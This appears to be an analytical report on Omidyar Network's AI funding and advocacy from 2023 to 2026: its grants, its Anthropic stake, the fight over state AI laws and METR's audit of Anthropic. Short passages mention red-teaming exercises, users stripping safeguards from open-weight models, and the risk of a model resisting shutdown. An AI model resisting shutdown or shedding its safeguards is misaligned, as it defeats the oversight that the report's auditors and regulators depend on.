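On 1 November 2023, while in Britain for an AI safety summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) described a network of funders that would coordinate their giving. Two of the ten, Omidyar Network and Democracy Fund, are Omidyar organisations. Cino and Perkins (2023), in *Philanthropies Launch $200 Million Initiative to Support Responsible Use and Innovation*, list the others as the Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Heising-Simons, Kapor and Mozilla foundations, the Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund.

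The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, objected that the same donors had funded groups that tried to censor conservative content online. The objection concerned their earlier grants, and the AI pledge had broader aims, including protections for workers and consumers.

Omidyar Network followed on 5 December with $30 million of its own, which it described as part of the joint initiative. In its announcement, Omidyar Network (2023) named several recipients and said what it expected of them. Its published list gives some of the grant amounts.

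The AFL-CIO Technology Institute was to help workers tell Congress and state legislatures how AI was changing their jobs. The grant in question is probably one for $250,000, dated two weeks later, to a sister body, the AFL-CIO Working for America Institute. That same month the AFL-CIO agreed to a partnership with Microsoft to bring workers' views into the design of AI, and in 2025 it launched a campaign for state laws on AI at work.

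Humane Intelligence, which Rumman Chowdhury co-founded, received $200,000 to expand its audits and "red teaming", in which people try to make a model produce unwanted output. It had just helped run a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference, where more than 2,000 people tested eight models. In late 2024 it worked with Singapore's government on a similar exercise, covering nine Asian countries, that tested models for cultural bias.

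The Collective Intelligence Project was to hold "AI Alignment Assemblies", forums that gather the public's views on how AI should behave. In its best-known experiment, from 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a test model on the resulting principles. This model showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and was about as capable. The project has since surveyed people in dozens of countries. Omidyar Network's grant list has no entry for the project, so the amount of funding is unclear.

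The list shows $100,000, approved in June 2023, for AI Now to study oversight and the concentration of power. AI Now is a research institute and among the industry's sharpest critics. In its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, it argued that the spread of AI was strengthening the companies that already dominated technology.

Economic Security Project Action, an advocacy group, received $400,000 and worked with the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, to design ways of governing AI, including a public option. Vanderbilt's Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal published *The National Security Case for Public AI* in 2024. The advocacy group's California affiliate co-sponsored the state's 2025 AI safety law, which created a body to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. This came closer to changing the law than any of these grantees' other work, although the cluster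 still needed money from the state budget.

All of these groups had other donors, and some of this work started before the grants, so Omidyar Network can claim only part of the credit. The four grants of known size total $950,000, about 3% of the $30 million. The announcement gives no breakdown of the rest.

### Investing in the industry it criticised

Some of the money went to private venture capital funds that were to back companies using generative AI for medical diagnosis, chip design, electric-car batteries and data analysis for small businesses. Months earlier, Kubzansky had written in an essay that venture capital makes start-ups answer to their investors before their users, workers or society. Eric Nee, editor of Stanford Social Innovation Review, noted in his introduction to the essay that Omidyar Network had itself invested more than $750 million in technology start-ups.

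Omidyar Network (2024) announced on 1 April that it had bought just under 50,000 shares in Anthropic, a leading AI developer, from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It paid $1.5 million, alongside $5 million from the Ford Foundation and $1 million from the Nathan Cummings Foundation, according to ImpactAlpha's *Impact investments in Anthropic's AI*. Kubzansky had made the first approach, asking a contact at Anthropic whether it would like a shareholder "who is invested in the mission components", as he recalled in ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. His main request was that workers have a say when companies deploy AI, he said in ImpactAlpha's *Omidyar Network, Kapor and SF foundations commit $25 million*.

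Omidyar Network gave two main reasons for choosing Anthropic, and both have weaknesses. It praised the constitution, the set of written principles that governs Anthropic's Claude models, for drawing on input from 1,000 Americans. That input came from an experiment by the Collective Intelligence Project, an Omidyar Network grantee, and Anthropic had by then adopted only one principle from it, on disability rights, for its public models. Omidyar Network also admired the trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, because it shields the company from investor pressure. In the same statement, Omidyar Network hoped that investors like itself would help protect Anthropic's mission, but the trust will shield the company from well-meaning investors too.

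Omidyar Network can still criticize Anthropic while investing in it, and its $1.5 million stake is tiny, but the incentive is a concern. Anthropic was worth about $18 billion in early 2024, so if Omidyar Network has kept its shares, an offering anywhere near $2 trillion would multiply their value many times. Strict limits on releasing models, or a successful public competitor, could reduce that value. Omidyar Network announced the purchase, so readers can at least take it into account, and it had also funded AI Now, which has no reason to go easy on Anthropic. Kubzansky did not see a conflict. As he prepared to step down in 2026, he urged like-minded investors to put money into every layer of AI and to join the policy debates, according to ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI*.

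### Immediate harms before extinction

Axios' *Philanthropists offer $30M for more inclusive AI* reported that Omidyar Network intended the $30 million to put immediate risks ahead of the existential risk that AI could wipe out humanity. Omidyar Network had hired the communications firm FGS Global to run focus groups that autumn. Participants wanted to prioritize harms such as racial bias, deepfakes and the misuse of intellectual property.

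Focus groups can show what worries people, and perhaps what will win public support, but not which risk is larger. Omidyar Network argued more convincingly in its statement on OpenAI that society cannot guard against long-term risks without first confronting the known ones. Regulators who learn to audit models for bias will have staff, legal powers and experience when more serious problems arise. Other donors, above all Open Philanthropy, were already funding research on extinction risk, so there was also a case for dividing the work.

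However, society can learn from a biased hiring tool and compensate the people it rejected, which would be impossible after an extinction. The methods for testing such tools also don't carry over very well to extinction risk. Checking whether a model treats applicants equally doesn't show whether it could help somebody make a virus or would resist being shut down. Kubzansky's essay quoted a May 2023 statement, signed by more than 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers, that ranked extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

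Omidyar Network's own paper does not fully fit the order of priorities. It lists bioweapons among the harms of generative AI, next to discrimination and lost jobs. In it, Omidyar Network asks leaders to steer away from "both current and extreme harms". Jawando used almost the same words in Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, where she welcomed the Harris pledge. None of the five grantees described above focused on bioweapons.

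One assumption behind the decision, that the extreme risks were distant, has aged badly. By November 2026, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was warning that AI might be automating its own development within a year and that this would probably kill everyone (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Mowshowitz is at the pessimistic end of opinion, but he was responding to measurements made inside a leading company. If he is even partly right, the long-term risks may arrive before regulators have finished learning from the immediate ones.

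### Public options and open models

A public option for AI means models or computing power that government provides or funds. Its supporters start from the same economics as Vipra and Korinek. If the market tends towards monopoly, new competitors may never appear on their own, and universities, hospitals and small companies will have to accept whatever terms the leading firms set. A public model would give them an alternative. Government would also gain engineers who understand the technology well enough to regulate it.

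The obvious objection is cost, because a government would have to keep paying for new training runs to stay near the frontier, and much of the money would go to the chip and cloud companies whose power it was trying to reduce. A state that runs a popular chatbot could also shape what citizens read or record what they ask, and Omidyar Network had listed governments among those who should not hold too much power. Vipra and Korinek suggested regulating the leading developers like public utilities, with rules on price, quality and equal access. This would avoid the cost of a second set of models. A public computing cluster seems easier to defend than a public chatbot, since researchers could use it without the state deciding what a model should say.

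Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, offer another way to avoid depending on the large companies. A business can adapt such a model without asking the developer's permission, and outside researchers can inspect it for flaws. Kubzansky favoured openness for these reasons, though his essay mostly discussed ordinary open-source software. In December 2023, Omidyar Network gave $250,000 to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains and releases open models.

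Open models have not yet reduced market concentration much. The Brookings article cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech in which closed models accounted for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open ones were often cheaper and nearly as good. Applications built on one company's model are costly to move to another. Open models also need computers to run on, so they do little to reduce dependence on cloud companies.

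The risk of misuse is more serious. A company can cut off a customer who asks its model for help with a weapon, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards with further training. Kubzansky acknowledged that a "bad actor" could use open code for evil purposes. Omidyar Network supported open-source infrastructure and warned of bioweapons in the same paper, but it did not explain how capable a model would have to be before releasing it became too dangerous.

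### Outside scrutiny by 2026

In Europe, Luminate worked for binding rules. As part of its work on data rights, it campaigned against advertising that relies on tracking people. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 bans targeting ads at children or by sensitive traits such as religion. Luminate also helped found what is now the European AI & Society Fund, a pool of foundation money that supported civil society groups during the negotiations on the EU AI Act. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply a year later. They allow the European Commission to demand documents from developers and to evaluate models itself. Many foundations and campaigners pushed for the Act, so Luminate's influence on the text is hard to isolate.

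American auditors still need the companies' permission. Omidyar Network's deadline of two to three years fell between September 2025 and September 2026. During that period, staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other compensation from the company.

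So inspection was still possible, but its findings had become difficult to share. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR admitted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Omidyar Network had expected the models' complexity to defeat auditors. Complexity did matter, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, but Anthropic's control over what METR could publish was at least as great an obstacle.

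Even with limited access, METR published two disagreements with Anthropic that a company assessing its own work would have been less likely to publish. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

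Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed with the White House to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report of 4 December in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. This resembles Omidyar Network's 2023 proposal, but each company will choose and pay its own auditor, whereas Omidyar Network wanted civil society to do the checking. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

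## AI regulation, funding coalitions and campaigns, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Americans were arguing about who should regulate AI as much as about how. Congress had not passed a general AI law, so states were passing their own. Many AI companies wanted preemption, in which federal law or action overrides state law. Omidyar Network opposed preemption throughout 2025, usually through statements by its chief executive, Mike Kubzansky.

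### State laws and the national rulebook

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation in Section 43201(c) of that year's budget bill. When the moratorium passed out of committee on 14 May, Kubzansky asked Congress to reject it, in a statement from Omidyar Network (2025). He praised the progress of five states, including Republican-led Ohio and North Dakota, and hoped Congress would copy ideas that state legislators were considering, such as outside evaluation of AI models, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting accidents.

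Kubzansky granted that a "patch-work of muddled regulations" is a risk for investors in AI companies, including Omidyar Network, but he did not think the answer was to ignore the issues for a decade. In a talk from the same month, *Shaping an Inclusive AI Future with Anamitra Deb of Omidyar Network*, his colleague Deb (2025) explained why regulation might help innovation. He compared rules to fences around a field, inside which companies can build freely, and gave emission standards some of the credit for more efficient cars and eventually electric ones.

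Cars are a good example of regulation that improved a product. But they support Omidyar Network's long-term aim, a strong federal law based on the best state ones, better than they support the defence of state laws in the meantime. US law generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars. California can seek an exemption, and other states may copy its rules, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards rather than fifty.

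Technology companies and venture capitalists argue for one national set of rules. They warn that separate state rules will slow innovation, hurt start-ups and help China, according to Pluribus News' *Omidyar Network funding pro-regulation groups to counter Big Tech lobbying*. A developer sells the same model everywhere, so it must either track every state's definitions and deadlines or follow the strictest state's rules nationwide. Large companies can afford the lawyers for this work more easily than small ones.

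James Czerniawski also makes a democratic argument in the Consumer Choice Center's *AMERICAN AI LEADERSHIP REQUIRES A NATIONAL FRAMEWORK*, where he objects to letting "four politically homogenous states" set standards that spread to all fifty. He has a point, since a voter in Florida cannot remove a legislator in California. But the 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their rules without putting federal ones in their place, so even people who wanted a single standard had a reason to oppose it.

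The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In an Omidyar Network statement on the vote, Kubzansky thanked partners including Demand Progress, Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project for their advocacy and research. It is hard to say how much these groups contributed to the result, because Republican governors and state attorneys general had also opposed the moratorium. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection but sees persistent pressure to centralise authority over AI.

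Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan. Omidyar Network (2025) welcomed the plan's support for open-source models, public research infrastructure, wider access to computing power and a new hub for research on AI and work. It had been requesting similar measures since 2023. However, it called the plan's premise, that regulation stifles innovation, "a dangerous fallacy". It also criticised the lack of liability rules, the demand for "ideological neutrality" in AI, and the rush to build data centres, which it expected to create few meaningful jobs. The last objection fits awkwardly with its support for more public computing, which also needs data centres.

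On 11 December President Trump issued an executive order to achieve some of what the Senate had refused. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to look at withholding broadband money from states with laws it considered onerous. The same day, Omidyar Network (2025) condemned the order as "banning state AI regulations". That was an overstatement, since a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. But a state that expects a lawsuit or a loss of funds may well hesitate to pass one.

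Kubzansky again opened by acknowledging that inconsistent or badly drafted rules are a risk to investors. He asked Congress and the administration to build a federal framework on the best features of state laws, and noted that 38 states had passed AI-related legislation that year. That number shows that concern about AI crossed party lines, but it is a poor measure of the laws' combined burden because many were narrow and covered subjects such as deepfakes.

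Omidyar's argument is more persuasive coming from an investor, since investors might be expected to want fewer rules. But Anthropic, in which Omidyar Network owns shares, had also opposed the moratorium, so he was not arguing against the interests of his organisation's best-known AI holding. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would hurt start-ups. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, California's AI safety law, but the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which answers Sacks fairly well on that law.

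### Money in the states

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, Kubzansky predicted in an Omidyar Network statement (2025) that the law's clarity would reassure investors. SB 53 was one of 17 AI-related bills that Omidyar Network endorsed in California that year, though the organization later withdrew one endorsement. Newsom signed nine of them. Omidyar Network then endorsed New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on safety plans, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December after negotiating changes.

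Omidyar Network had also put at least $10 million into Californian non-profits, research groups and companies over about 18 months, according to Pluribus News. Deb told the outlet that the number of bills signed was "a very immediate metric of success". Six of the seven bills backed by the Tech Oversight Project's California campaign became law in 2025, as did four of the dozen backed by a technology initiative at California Common Cause, another grantee. The metric depends heavily on which bills a group chooses, and a group could improve its record by supporting only those likely to pass anyway.

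The Tech Oversight Project campaigns for tighter regulation of large technology companies. Omidyar Network approved a $150,000 grant to the group in December 2023, according to the network's published grant list, and has since supported its California work with an undisclosed sum. In May 2025 the group circulated other organisations' criticism of the moratorium, along with a news report that OpenAI had put federal preemption on a wish list for the Trump administration (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). The moratorium, which the campaign opposed, failed in July.

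The Center for Humane Technology, which earlier helped promote the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, has also received Omidyar money, but the published lists of grants and gifts cited here do not give an amount. Its most consequential AI work concerns companion chatbots. It advised the lawyers of Megan Garcia, who sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle, leaving the free speech question undecided.

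Omidyar Network shares the concern. Deb argued in his 2025 talk that nobody under 18 can properly understand how a companion chatbot might manipulate them, and that for them the risks seem to outweigh the benefits. His argument leads roughly to a complete ban for minors. Common Sense Media, a grantee of his organisation, sponsored a California bill to restrict such chatbots for children. Newsom vetoed it because he feared that its broad terms might amount to such a ban.

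The Tech Transparency Project investigates technology companies. Omidyar Network's foundation gave it $200,000 in 2021 and $350,000 in 2022, and Democracy Fund gave its parent organisation $100,000 in both 2023 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Campaign for Accountability Inc*, a page compiled from tax filings. In January 2026, the project reported finding dozens of apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could use AI to undress people in photographs. Apple removed 28 of them, and Google suspended others. The result was quick and measurable, but it came more than three years after the last of these Omidyar Network grants.

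Neither the *Omidyar Family 501 (c)(4) Disclosures Archive (2019-2023)* nor the *2024 Omidyar Family 501(c)(4) Disclosures* lists any of the three groups among the family's own gifts to 501(c)(4) organisations. In 2024, $13.1 million of the $16.4 million total went to Democracy Fund Voice, Democracy Fund's advocacy arm. However, these lists leave out what Omidyar organisations give separately. Omidyar Network makes its advocacy grants through its limited liability company. Kanter, then Omidyar Network's chief advocacy officer, explained that the company did not have to disclose these grants in the way a foundation would, and voluntarily published the names of the 2019 recipients, but not the amounts.

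Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a policy group funded by technology companies, complained to Pluribus News that Omidyar Network funds several non-profits that can form "an echo chamber". The moratorium campaign offers some evidence for this. The Tech Oversight Project quoted the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, among others. Omidyar Network's foundation, Omidyar Network Fund, gave the think tank $600,000 in 2024, according to the foundation's tax return (*Form 990-PF*). A quarter of that was for technology policy, and the rest was for storytelling and work on trade unions.

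In response to this kind of objection, Omidyar Network's *Who We Are* states that grantees have complete control over their programmes and public statements. Most also have other donors. Omidyar Network's foundation supplied only about an eighth of the $4.4 million in grants that Grantable records for the Tech Transparency Project's parent between 2020 and 2024. Kovacevich is right that a legislator who hears from five groups may not realise that they share a funder. But sharing a funder doesn't make the groups wrong, and a funder that looks for groups it agrees with will end up with grantees that agree with one another, even if it never tells them what to say.

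### Michele Jawando and Humanity AI

In March 2026 Omidyar Network announced that its president, Michele Jawando, would succeed Kubzansky in April. She is a civil rights lawyer who once managed Google's public policy partnerships. Action News Jax's *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder's philanthropy* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes her plans to consult communities that AI companies tend to overlook, influence state legislatures and support research that benefits ordinary people. One example to follow is a New York law championed by the Model Alliance, a grantee, that requires fashion workers' consent before anyone creates digital replicas of them. Jawando also wanted to identify responsible ways to build data centres, a more constructive approach than her organisation's complaint in July 2025.

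That week the Trump administration was retaliating against Anthropic, which had refused to let the government use its technology for military purposes without restriction. Jawando said the problem was that "we don't have a public governance framework", which left each company to decide how responsible to be. She did not present the dispute as a contest between a good company and bad ones. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 looks inadequate by that standard, though Omidyar Network does not appear to have commented publicly on it.

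Jawando also co-chairs Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that in October 2025 pledged $500 million over five years. Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation lead it jointly. The other members, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025), are the Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. Each member agreed to make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Six of the ten had joined the $200 million pledge of 2023.

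Humanity AI's $500 million total covers two kinds of grants, so news reports that describe it as a $500 million fund are misleading. Members make "aligned" grants from their own budgets, to recipients they choose. They also contribute to a pooled fund, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages and which makes grants in the coalition's name. The foundations promised that the aligned grants would include new money, but did not say how much of the $500 million they would have spent on such work anyway.

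The pooled fund is much smaller, judging by its first round. In May 2026 the coalition announced just over $18 million, less than 4% of the pledge. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* breaks it down:

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten organisations, $500,000 each | $5 million |
| AI Civics, a programme of public discussions that starts in libraries | $3 million |
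| Open call for further applicants | $10 million |

The ten include the AI Now Institute and TechEquity, which are critics of the industry, and the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and campaigners together. The Council on Foreign Relations will analyse policy, the Pulitzer Center will train journalists to report on AI, and Student Defense will write guidance for colleges. The research institute Data & Society leads AI Civics with the Digital Public Library of America. At least six of these 12 organisations already had Omidyar Network funding, so the first round strengthened an existing network more than it enlarged it.

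The open call, planned for the summer of 2026, was supposed to correct that by reaching organisations close to the people AI affects most. Humanity AI does not appear to have announced any winners by early December.

Even Humanity AI's full pledge, which averages $100 million a year, is small beside the industry. OpenAI alone reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web, or more than $100 million a day. Political spending is a more relevant comparison, because OpenAI spends most of its revenue on computers and staff, not on persuading anybody. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, which it can spend on elections. Humanity AI could match that amount for a year, but charitable foundations cannot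 spend money on elections, and election spending is the kind of pressure that legislators notice most.

### Paying for journalism about AI

Omidyar Network has run a programme called Reporters in Residence since 2023. The January 2026 class was its largest, with nine freelance journalists, and Omidyar Network (2026) said they would focus largely on power in the AI industry. For instance, Sylvia Varnham O'Regan planned to investigate how technology companies influence AI policy, and Sharon Weinberger planned to investigate the relationship between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon. For six months, each reporter gets a stipend, travel expenses and access to Omidyar Network's staff and partners, and keeps full editorial control.

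Omidyar Network also approved $250,000 for the Associated Press in December 2023, and its foundation's 2024 tax return lists a payment of the same size for investigating and reporting on the effects of generative AI. The two entries probably describe a single grant. The Associated Press discloses Omidyar Network's support and states that it alone is responsible for its content.

Editorial control protects a reporter from a funder who wants to change a story, but it has much less effect on the earlier choice of reporters and subjects. A programme that selects people to examine corporate power will produce stories about corporate power, even if nobody at Omidyar Network reads a draft. Access to partners can also influence coverage, because a reporter who needs an expert quickly may call a grantee. Freelancers with uncertain incomes also have some reason not to annoy an organisation that might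 fund them again.

The Associated Press story about Jawando's appointment calls Omidyar Network left-leaning and discloses the grant. Besides Jawando and Kubzansky, it quotes only the head of a non-profit accelerator, who welcomed the appointment. This is weak evidence that the grant influenced the story, because short profiles of new chief executives are often friendly. Still, an interview with someone like Kovacevich would have improved it. Without such grants, fewer reporters would probably cover AI full time, and technology companies, which employ large communications teams, would have an easier time getting their version published.

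### What Omidyar has said himself

Omidyar's name appears in much of the coverage of these campaigns, but he has made no widely reported statement on AI or on Elon Musk's political power. Omidyar Network's statements on AI law in 2025 quoted Kubzansky or were issued in the organisation's name. Omidyar may have commented in places that attracted little notice, but his staff made the arguments about preemption and AI companions. His wife Pam, but not Omidyar himself, was a director of Omidyar Network's foundation in 2024, and the tax return lists her work for it as 0.12 hours (about seven minutes) a week.

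Omidyar probably came closest to the subject in a short October 2017 post introducing the white paper on social media. He wrote that dealing with social media's harms would take "input and influence" from civil society as well as from government and the technology industry. That describes fairly well the AI work his organisations have since funded, but he was writing about Facebook and Twitter, five years before ChatGPT.

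In a post about Pierre and Pam Omidyar's 2019 gifts, The Omidyar Group said the couple wanted to protect democratic institutions and had given nothing to any candidate or party since 2011. Musk, by contrast, spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024. But the Omidyars have funded political groups. Their disclosures for 2020 include $45 million for the Civic Action Fund, to expand voter outreach, and $1 million for Republican Voters Against Trump, which campaigned against Trump's re-election that year.
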